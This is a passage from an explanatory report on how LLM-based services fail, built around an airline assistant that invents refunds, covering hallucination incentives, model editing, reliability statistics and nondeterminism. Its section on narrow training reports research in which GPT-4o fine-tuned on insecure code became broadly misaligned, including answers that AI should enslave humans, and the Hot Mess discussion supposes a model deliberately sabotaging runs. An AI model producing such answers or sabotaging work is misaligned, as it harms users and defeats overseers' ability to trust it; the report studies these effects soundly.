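They then tested whether accuracy scores discourage a known remedy. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 4,326 factual questions. The remedy had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it. When each question came with its scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models, even when errors carried no penalty. For the no-penalty case, the researchers changed the remedy to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

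None of this involves a slip by a developer. The loss function exists before the failure and is easy to identify, but removing it would also remove the model's competence. The grading scheme is a better candidate for repair because a developer could change it and keep the rest of the training. But every later model would behave differently on many questions besides the ones earlier models got wrong.

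Sources disagree about whether a sound counterpart exists. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with a true answer, so "I don't know" counts as one. The two results are compatible because a model can avoid all false statements by answering few enough questions, even though no model can answer everything correctly.

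The airline's false refund fits this account only loosely, because retrieval gives the model the rule every time, so the error doesn't come from a rare fact missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues do allow for errors that come from a poor model instead of missing knowledge. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted letters reliably. The assistant may have a similar weakness. If so, the error comes from how well it uses the retrieved page, and the training objective explains less of it.

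### Editing the weights

Model editing is the most direct attempt to treat a fault as something located in the weights. An editing method takes one fact, such as the city of a company's head office, and computes a small change to some of the weights. The aim is to change the model's answer to a question about that fact, however it is worded, without changing the model's other behavior.

The measured success of model editing depends heavily on the test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied each edit to a fresh copy of a model. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEND, scored 0.964 and 0.967 on the usual test, but 0.741 and 0.288 on a test closer to real use.

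Repeated edits can do worse damage. *ManiEdit* (2026) found that two older methods reduced a model's accuracy on three ordinary language tasks to nearly zero within 100 edits in a row, and a third did so by 500. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed within one or two percentage points of the unedited model's through 500 edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports similar stability on six tasks. Its model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices. Protecting those directions largely preserved general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits.

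Engineers can therefore change many facts without wrecking a model. It is harder to establish that the edits leave everything else undisturbed, because engineers can only check what they think to measure. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested something that the standard tests omit. After 1,000 edits to a model with about 7 billion weights, Anand measured, for 174 facts that no edit had touched, how strongly the model favoured its remembered answer over a different answer in a supplied passage.

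With the gentlest editing method, every edit succeeded and the model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam stayed at 62.75%, but the model became worse at telling reliable passages from unreliable ones. In the quarter of decisions where it favoured one answer most strongly, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. On searches that returned a correct, an outdated and a misleading document together, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Random weight changes of the same size caused almost none of this harm.

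Anand also tried to locate the damage within the network. The editing method MEMIT had changed five layers. Applying the change to any one layer alone had almost no effect, and undoing it in any one layer repaired only about half the damage. Even with an exact list of the altered weights, which nobody has for a model that went wrong in training, an investigator cannot identify a single layer at fault.

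These results come from small models and a deliberately difficult retrieval test, and the newer methods may do better on it. Good exam scores alone would not show that they do, since Anand's gentlest edits left the exam score unchanged. The airline's assistant depends on reading retrieved pages correctly, so an edit that removed the medical refund could make it worse at using every other page.

### Narrow training with broad effects

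Developers more often repair models by further training, and here too a narrow change can affect unrelated behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect first reported in 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment on it. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, a second model rated 20% of the answers misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%. Betley and colleagues named the effect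 emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. The code therefore cannot be the whole fault, and the researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind it matters. They also looked for a point in training when the model had learned the narrow task but not the broad misbehaviour, and concluded that stopping early would not separate the two.

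The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. The original experiment found 6% misaligned answers on a wider set of 48 questions, compared with 20% on the narrower set. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it sensitive to minor properties of the training data. It also found that the model's apparent rapid recovery with a few good examples was largely an artefact of response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, but that nobody has settled why training on narrow data generalises so widely.

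Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, came closest to finding something an engineer could remove. Nadaf had a model with 14 billion weights process the same responses twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity lay along a few directions shared across topics. When Nadaf added those directions to the untouched model's activity, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

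Blocking the directions throughout the model's training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The narrow behaviour that the training was meant to instil also disappeared, but this is partly an artefact of scoring misalignment and the narrow behaviour on the same scale. Nadaf made three attempts to edit the directions out of the weights after training, and all of them failed. In one, the directions re-formed almost entirely inside the space Nadaf had cleared.

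These results come from a single model, and Nadaf's own runs with insecure code did not reproduce the control result that Betley and colleagues relied on. Models trained on the "educational" version were misaligned at least as often. If the main finding is right, though, it counts against the idea of a sound counterpart, because the directions were already in the well-behaved model, which may use them for harmless work such as writing a convincing villain. They would be faults only in the sense that any useful part of a system is a fault when it contributes to harm.

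A model can sometimes be repaired without locating the fault. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a short course of training on harmless examples, even from another field, notably reduced the misalignment. Even if the retrained model passes every available test, it can remain unclear whether the training removed the cause or made its effects rarer.

### The system prompt

The system prompt looks much more like a program. Suppose the airline's prompt contains the line "Always offer the customer a way forward", and deleting it cuts the rate of invented refunds from 2% to 0.5%. The line was there before the failures, anyone can read it, and a better prompt would not include it. But the model takes in the whole prompt before every reply, so the deletion may also make the assistant curter about lost luggage. Some invented refunds also remain, so the line was one of several causes.

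Kalai and colleagues added text to each question stating that an abstention would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. On a scale with that penalty, the added text raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. When the stated reward for abstaining was three quarters of a point, equivalent to a three-point penalty, all four models scored below zero on a scale with that penalty, so each would have done better by never answering.

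### Insufficiency, flaw and legal defect

Other fields also have systems that fail with nothing broken in them, and have coined terms that drop some of the four conditions. The automotive standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction in driver assistance and automated driving. Its central term, functional insufficiency, means an incomplete or inadequate specification or a limit on what the system can do. An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The camera's limited contrast range is the insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition.

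This scheme describes the assistant better than the idea of a bug does. The assistant has a limited ability to stick to the refund page, and the mention of an illness triggers the failure. Sampling makes the fit less exact, because the trigger makes a false promise more likely but not certain. Under the scheme, engineers should also reduce the risk by any suitable means, such as restricting where the system operates, so they can act without finding a faulty part.

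Proposals for reporting problems with AI systems use "flaw" more broadly than the 2004 taxonomy, which treats it as a short name for a kind of fault. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, so a reproducible pattern of bad output is enough. The wider sense suits reporting because an outside researcher who can reach the model only through a chat window can document a behaviour but cannot locate its cause.

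European product law requires even less. Under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not show which component caused the harm or that anyone was careless. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The Directive has been in force since December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

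A model can therefore be defective in law without containing a defect that an engineer could find, and the reverse also happens. The Directive compensates death, injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer who missed out on a refund would have to rely on other law.

### Fault lists that list failures

Some recent classifications use the word "fault" for what the 2004 taxonomy calls a failure. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection in Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, defines a "behavior fault" as a deliberate change that shifts some measure of a service's output. It states that "A fault is not defined by its cause." Its classes of fault include changes in the share of requests that the service declines and in the share of replies that the supplied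 documents do not support.

The definition makes sense for Gaikwad's purpose, which is to measure how quickly monitoring software detects a change in output. The software records the same rise in refusals whether an engineer altered the prompt or the weights. But the definition would mislead someone trying to repair the service, because "a rise in unsupported replies" restates the failure that needs explaining.

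Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists fifteen failure modes in three groups and mixes symptoms with possible causes. Hallucination and self-contradiction describe the output, but lost context and a broken external tool are possible causes of such output. If the assistant invents a refund because the refund page has dropped out of its context, the incident belongs under both "hallucinations" and "loss of context". Anyone counting incidents by category would have to count this one twice or choose between the symptom and the cause. The introduction to the list also calls the third group "faults", while the group's heading calls them "failures".

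Researchers can list actual faults where the causes are accessible. Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues (2020) compiled such a list for deep learning software from code repositories, programmers' questions and interviews. It includes faults a developer can look for, such as a wrong loss function or input data in the wrong shape.

### Does "inevitable" mean that nobody is responsible?

If a model's errors have no removable cause, people may conclude that nobody could have prevented them. Chacón Sartori writes that error, in people and models alike, is "not a flaw to be eliminated but a feature to be understood". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned against a similar attitude to ordinary software in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. If people regard bugs as a natural hazard of programming, she argued, they see harm from a bug as bad luck and stop asking who could have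 avoided it. One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody proves it was careless.

A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and two colleagues extended the argument to machine learning in 2022. There, a developer can use statistics to make the excuse more respectable, by describing any wrong output as one of the errors expected from a model that is right on average. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), connects the arbitrary results that chance produces in machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process.

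Every useful system fails sometimes, and treating each failure as someone's misconduct would keep good systems out of use. But the theorem of Kalai and colleagues supports only the claim that models calibrated to their training text will give some wrong answers. It does not show that a particular answer had to be wrong. People decide how to grade a model, whether to let it abstain and which questions to give it. After its own test produced 200 false promises in 10,000 conversations, the airline could have sent every reply that promised money to a clerk, or answered refund questions from a table.

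## Random or systematic: what kind of failure is a bad sample?

The refund program underpays every passenger who cancels exactly 24 hours after booking, while the assistant invents a medical refund in about 2% of its replies to the same message. Safety engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones and use different methods against each. Before applying those methods to the assistant, the airline's engineers would need to know which kind of failure the invented refund is.

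### Why standards treat software failures as systematic

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes its definitions of two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and eliminating that cause requires changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles, keeps this distinction. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes a random hardware failure as one that may occur unpredictably during a part's lifetime but follows a probability distribution.

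Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but its manufacturer can estimate how many relays will. If a part fails 100 times per billion hours, 10,000 cars that each run for 10,000 hours will have about ten failures. Replacing worn relays helps, and so does fitting a spare, because two relays seldom wear out in the same hour.

Software doesn't wear out, and a new computer would not correct the sign in the refund program. Anyone can reproduce the failure by entering 24 hours. The underpayments are irregular only because customers cancel at irregular times. According to a note in IEC 61508, engineers cannot accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, reports that the standards committees left systematic failures out of failure-rate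 calculations, reasoning that a change could fix them permanently.

Aviation has a similar policy. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft hardware must meet numerical limits on failure probability, but software guidelines deliberately avoid such limits. Instead, software developers must follow a more rigorous process when a failure would have more serious effects.

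### Faults that come and go

Many software failures are still irregular. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if people can reactivate it at will, and elusive if they cannot do so systematically. The wrong sign is a solid fault, while a booking system that loses a reservation only when two requests arrive in the same millisecond has an elusive one. Avižienis and colleagues judge that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because activating them takes a complicated combination of internal state and outside requests. They group these faults with temporary physical disturbances as "intermittent faults", because the two show up in similar ways.

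An elusive fault can become solid once someone has worked out all the conditions that trigger it. If a tester can make two bookings collide on purpose, the reservation disappears every time. To do the same with a generative service, an engineer has to control everything that can vary between replies.

| Source of variation | What changes | What the engineer needs in order to repeat a reply |
|---|---|---|
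| Deliberate sampling | the token drawn at each step | the random seed |
| Batching of requests | the order in which the chip adds numbers | the same batching, or software unaffected by it |
| Context | chat history, retrieved pages, today's date | the full text that the model received |
| Silent updates | weights, filters or serving software | the exact version of each |

Sampling is often the easiest of these to control. Serving software normally draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the seed is the same and nothing else has changed, the false promise should recur every time.

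Batching is a less obvious source of variation. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported the results of sending a large, openly released Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of the city.

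The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one has the higher probability, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

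A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same output, so Thinking Machines rejected the common explanation that blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. The customer, however, cannot see or control what other people are asking at that moment. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new calculations were slower. On a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55, and 42 after some optimisation.

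*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also affect a model's output. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, are especially sensitive because a rounding difference at an early token can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy.

### Is the failure the reply or the rate?

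Suppose the airline has agreed to tolerate invented refunds in up to 3% of replies to messages about illness, and one customer receives a reply with an invented refund. We could count that reply as a failure. Or we could say that a single sample proves nothing about a system that works by chance, and that the service fails only when invented refunds exceed the agreed rate in its distribution of replies.

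Engineers need the rate to compare versions. If an update raises the share of invented refunds from 0.1% to 2%, no single reply reveals the change, because both versions can produce the same sentence. But the airline has misled the customer whatever the rate is. The 3% limit also depends on judging individual replies, because someone has to decide which ones are bad before counting them. Under the 2004 taxonomy, each false promise is a service failure, and exceeding the agreed rate is a dependability failure.

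Two assistants with the same average failure rate can also differ in a way that matters for repair. Suppose each answers 10,000 differently worded messages about illness. The scattered assistant has a 2% chance of inventing a refund in each reply. The consistent assistant always invents one for 200 of the messages and never for the rest. Each makes about 200 false promises. A customer who receives one and resends the same message will probably get the right answer from the scattered assistant, but will get the false promise again from the consistent one.

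Pai deliberately models a consistent system as if it were scattered. In Pai's example, a neural network looks for no-entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It doesn't sample, so the same image always gets the same answer, and its failures are systematic. But nobody knows which images will arrive, so Pai defines the probability of failure as the total probability of all the images that the network gets wrong:

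$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network is wrong about image $x$, and 0 otherwise. The system examines 12 images of a sign and overlooks the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If misses were independent and each image had a 10% chance of one, the system would overlook about one sign in 20,000. But consecutive images of the same sign look alike. In the extreme case where the network misses a given sign in all 12 images or in none, the system overlooks one sign in ten. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, so uses the calculation to set requirements for the network but not to verify that it meets them.

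### Reproduce, fix, rerun

A programmer who finds a solid fault reproduces the failure, changes the code and reruns the test. For the refund program, one run before the change and one after are enough to check the 24-hour case. But the assistant has a 98% chance of responding correctly to the illness message on a single run, even if nobody has repaired anything.

If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this chance to reach 95% when $p$ is 2%, the tester needs

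$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

It therefore takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the software reuses one seed or returns a stored reply, the runs are not independent, and 149 of them may reveal no more than a single run would.

Suppose the engineers then change the system prompt, and all 149 new runs are correct. How reassuring this is depends on the alternatives they are considering.

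| True failure rate after the change | Chance that all 149 runs are right |
|---|---|
| 2% (no improvement) | 4.9% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 86% |

The clean result makes it unlikely that the change had no effect, but it doesn't show that the failure is gone. A change that cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, as deleting one line of the prompt did in the earlier example, would pass this test almost half the time. The tester would need 598 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate.

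Saving the seed helps with the first step of the routine because it can reproduce the original false promise for inspection. It doesn't help with the last step. Once the engineers edit the prompt, the probabilities shift and the same random numbers may select different tokens, so a correct reply with the old seed could be luck.

If the engineers can see the model's probabilities, they can replay the conversation up to the word where the reply went wrong and compare the probability of "can" before and after the change. This avoids waiting for a rare draw, but it checks only one wording of the false promise, and the assistant may make the same promise in other words.

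### Measuring the variable part of error

The scattered and consistent assistants are extremes, and a real model can be anywhere between them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured where several models fall. They usually took at least 30 samples per question from an unchanged model and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

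Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

To apply this to the airline, we can score a reply 1 if it invents a refund and 0 if it doesn't, so the correct score is always 0. If a message leads to an invented refund with probability $q$, the average squared error is $q$, of which $q^2$ is squared bias and $q(1-q)$ is variance. The two assistants have the same average error, but variance makes up 98% of it for the scattered assistant, whose $q$ is 0.02 for every message, and none of it for the consistent assistant, whose $q$ is either 0 or 1 for each message.

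The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts still had higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

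The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, but the results were noisy. In an artificial task, networks learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the minimum of a function, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

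Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved with model size. RobertM also objects that "incoherence" suggests muddled thinking, when the measure only compares the variance and bias components of error. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent because its behaviour never varies.

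Someone replying from the paper's side agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the approach. He considers high variance with very little bias a much better position, and expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do.

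The airline arithmetic supports RobertM's view of what the measure means. If every question has the same failure probability $q$, the variance share is $1-q$, so rare failures always count as highly incoherent. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in 100 would score 99%. The measure shows how consistently failures repeat, which a tester needs to know, but it doesn't show whether they serve a goal.

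*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one because of how the question is built, regardless of the model. The critique accepts the correlation itself, which is enough for planning tests, because failures on long tasks are likely to need more repetitions to reproduce. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different remedies, so the airline couldn't tell from a high score what to repair.

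The method also requires a known right answer, because bias is error relative to a target. Hägele and colleagues believe none of their tasks had a seriously mistaken training objective. When the objective is wrong, they expect consistent error to dominate as models become more capable.

### Do the old terms still sort cases?

The standards classify the invented refund in opposite ways. Ladkin stresses that "random" in IEC 61508 means "that your kit breaks", not what it means in statistics. The standard counts every other failure of a safety-related system as systematic. The airline's hardware worked, so by this rule the invented refund is a systematic failure. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) draws the same conclusion for medical systems, but notes that the standard is not explicit about machine learning.

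ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on the reliability of safety systems, draws the line between random and systematic failures differently. Its definition of a random failure, quoted in the online glossary IADC Lexicon under *Random Failure*, allows the failure to depend on a demand as well as on time. The examples include human lapses from stress or tiredness. In the same entry, a systematic failure is one that happens with probability 1 whenever certain conditions are met. If a model makes a false promise in 2% of its replies to the same message, the failure is therefore random, unless the conditions include the seed and the batch.

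*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) goes further and describes all machine-learning models as stochastic and therefore subject to random errors. That is too broad, because Pai's sign detector always gives the same output for the same image.

| | Worn relay | Wrong sign in the refund program | Refund invented in 2% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | physical wear | design | design |
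| Same conditions, same failure? | not predictably | always | in 2% of draws |
| Can engineers estimate a rate? | yes | only if they know how often the trigger occurs | yes, for a fixed message and configuration |
| Does identical new hardware help? | yes | no | no |

Engineers who knew the origin of a failure in a relay or an ordinary program could usually tell how it would recur and whether they could put a rate on it. They can't infer this from the origin when a model samples its outputs. The invented refund comes from the design, so only a change to the service can remove it, but it appears by chance, so engineers have to study it with repeated trials.

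The terms "random" and "systematic" still fit many of the service's failures. A memory chip that decays and corrupts a weight causes a random hardware failure. Retrieval code that cuts off the refund page causes a systematic failure, as does a model that gives the same false answer every time. Neither label is enough for a bad sample, because an engineer needs to know both the cause and the rate. A usable report would describe the invented refund as a design failure that occurs in about 2% of draws, and would name the message and the service configuration that produced it.

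## Reliability: can a failure probability be stated and supported?

The 2% rate of invented refunds describes replies to a single message, but the airline needs to know how often the assistant will fail across all the different messages customers send. This is a question about reliability, which the international vocabulary of dependability defines as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval under given conditions. A reliability figure therefore means little without a stated requirement, length of use and set of conditions.

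### Demands and how often they occur

Some systems run continuously, such as an engine controller, and engineers describe them by failures per hour. Others act only when someone or something calls on them, and each such occasion is a demand. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in actual use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines the profile with an oracle to define the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD), a measure that IEC 61508 applies to safety functions:

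$$\text{PFD} = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_{op}}\big[O_F(X,f(X))\big] = \sum_{x} O_F(x,f(x))\,P_{op}(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the system's response to demand $x$, and $P_{op}(x)$ is the probability of that demand. The oracle $O_F$ returns 1 if the response is a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. Pai's sum for the taxiing aircraft has the same form.

If one paid cancellation in 500 falls in the hour that the refund program gets wrong, as in the earlier example, the program's probability of failure on demand is 0.2%. If a second airline ran the same program but emailed customers a last reminder just before the deadline, and one paid cancellation in 50 then fell in that hour, the probability there would be 2%.

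Zhao's formula assumes that the same demand always gets the same response. For a model that samples, we can replace the 0 or 1 with $q(x)$, the probability that a reply to $x$ is a failure, and the sum becomes $\sum_x q(x)\,P_{op}(x)$. The tester then has to estimate $q(x)$ as well as the profile.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Zhao separates two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that engineers can remove their causes, and it favours hard, varied and suspicious inputs. Acceptance testing evaluates the system as if it were already in service, to determine whether the evidence supports a stated limit on failures.

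Finding and removing many faults may hardly improve reliability. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults users had run into each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent $100 \times 1/5{,}000 = 0.02$ failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many.

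Someone who collects 100 bizarre prompts that break the assistant and trains away each failure may be removing faults that would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. The calculation also assumes that removing one fault does not change the rest of the system. Anand's editing experiments give reason to doubt this for learned models.

Zhao places difficult benchmarks closer to debug testing, because their designers choose tasks that expose weaknesses. These tests can still help estimate reliability if the tester corrects for the choice of inputs. Suppose messages about illness are 1% of the airline's traffic but half of a 1,000-message test, and the assistant fails on 10 of those 500 and on 1 of the other 500. The raw failure rate is 1.1%. Weighted by real traffic, it is $0.01 \times 2\% + 0.99 \times 0.2\% \approx 0.22\%$. This correction cannot account for kinds of message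 the test left out.

### Ten considerations

Zhao lists ten things an assessor must settle before estimating reliability, and compares how hard they are to settle for systems ranging from a tossed coin to a language model. For the airline's assistant, the answers would be roughly as follows.

| Consideration | Tossed coin | Airline's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | chance of heads | chance of a serious failure |
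| Unit | one toss | one conversation, of any length |
| Failure and severity | tails | anything from a clumsy phrase to a false promise of money |
| Oracle | look at the coin | a clerk or a judge model, either of which can be wrong |
| Random process | the same chance each time | sampling, with outcomes that may be graded |
| Dependence | none | shared customers, earlier turns, shared outages |
| Operational profile | none needed | a changing mix of questions, languages and histories |
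| Local robustness | does not apply | the same question in other words |
| Estimation | a standard interval | an interval that also allows for an uncertain profile and judge |
| Lifetime of the claim | as long as the coin is unchanged | until someone changes the service, its users or the judge |

The choice of unit alone can change the failure probability several-fold. If each reply has a 2% chance of a serious error and a conversation contains five replies, the chance of at least one error per conversation is $1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%$, assuming independence. The assessor also has to decide how to count conversations that the assistant hands over to staff. If 20 conversations in 1,000 contain an error and the assistant hands over another 80, the failure rate is 2% if handovers count as good service and 10% if they don't.

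Judges add errors of their own. Suppose 2% of conversations contain a serious failure, and a judge model catches 80% of these but also flags 3% of the rest. It will flag $0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 4.5\%$ of all conversations, and about two thirds of its flags will be false alarms. The airline could calculate the true rate if it knew the judge's error rates, but it needs experts to check a sample to learn those. Zhao points out that agreement between several judges can't replace this check, because they may share a bias. Human judges also make errors. In work by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2024) that Zhao cites, participants overlooked some of the models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

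Rewording matters because an operational profile usually groups messages by what the customer wants. Customers in the group "refund after illness" phrase the request in many ways, and Zhao writes $K_u(\cdot \mid d)$ for how often the user population $u$ expresses demand $d$ in each way. If 80% of customers use wordings that fail 1% of the time and 20% use wordings that fail 6% of the time, the group's failure rate is 2%. A tester who tries only one wording will report 1% or 6%. In real tests, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. That result doesn't give an operational failure rate, because nobody knows how often users would produce the formats that lowered accuracy.

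Earlier turns in a conversation also affect later ones. Once the assistant has promised a medical refund, the promise is part of the context for its next reply, which may explain how to claim the refund. Five false statements in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence of a high failure rate than five in separate conversations.

Finally, the evidence goes out of date. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2023) found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. A claim about the assistant applies to only one service configuration, and even an edit to the refund page can call for new tests. Zhao suggests full test campaigns after major changes and lighter monitoring in between.

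### The effect of the task mix

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next $n$ tasks without a failure, when the tasks are independent draws from an operational profile $\pi$. If $\theta$ is the chance of success on one random task, then $R(n,\pi) = \theta^n$. The definition requires a fresh session for each task, so it excludes assistants that remember earlier conversations and agents whose tasks build on one another.

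Their method, HIP-LLM, sorts tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps where data are scarce. The method also takes a range of prior beliefs instead of one, so it gives a range of estimates. Suppose a coin shows three heads in ten tosses, and the prior beliefs count as one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails. The estimated chance of heads then runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. With thousands of tosses, the range would be very narrow.

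A range of priors does not settle which tasks people will bring. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested this with two reading-comprehension benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which uses multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then assumed three different shares of RACE-H questions in actual use. Their results are bands on a graph, but simply weighting the raw scores shows the same pattern:

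| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models look almost equally reliable when few of the questions come from RACE-H, but when many do, Sonnet 4.5 is nearly 40 times as likely to get through ten tasks without a failure. The middle share is RACE-H's portion of the combined data, so anyone who pools the two benchmarks is assuming an operational profile, perhaps without noticing. None of the three shares comes from measured use. Running more questions would narrow the estimates for each benchmark but would not show which row applies to a given user.

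### A claim that 119 conversations can support

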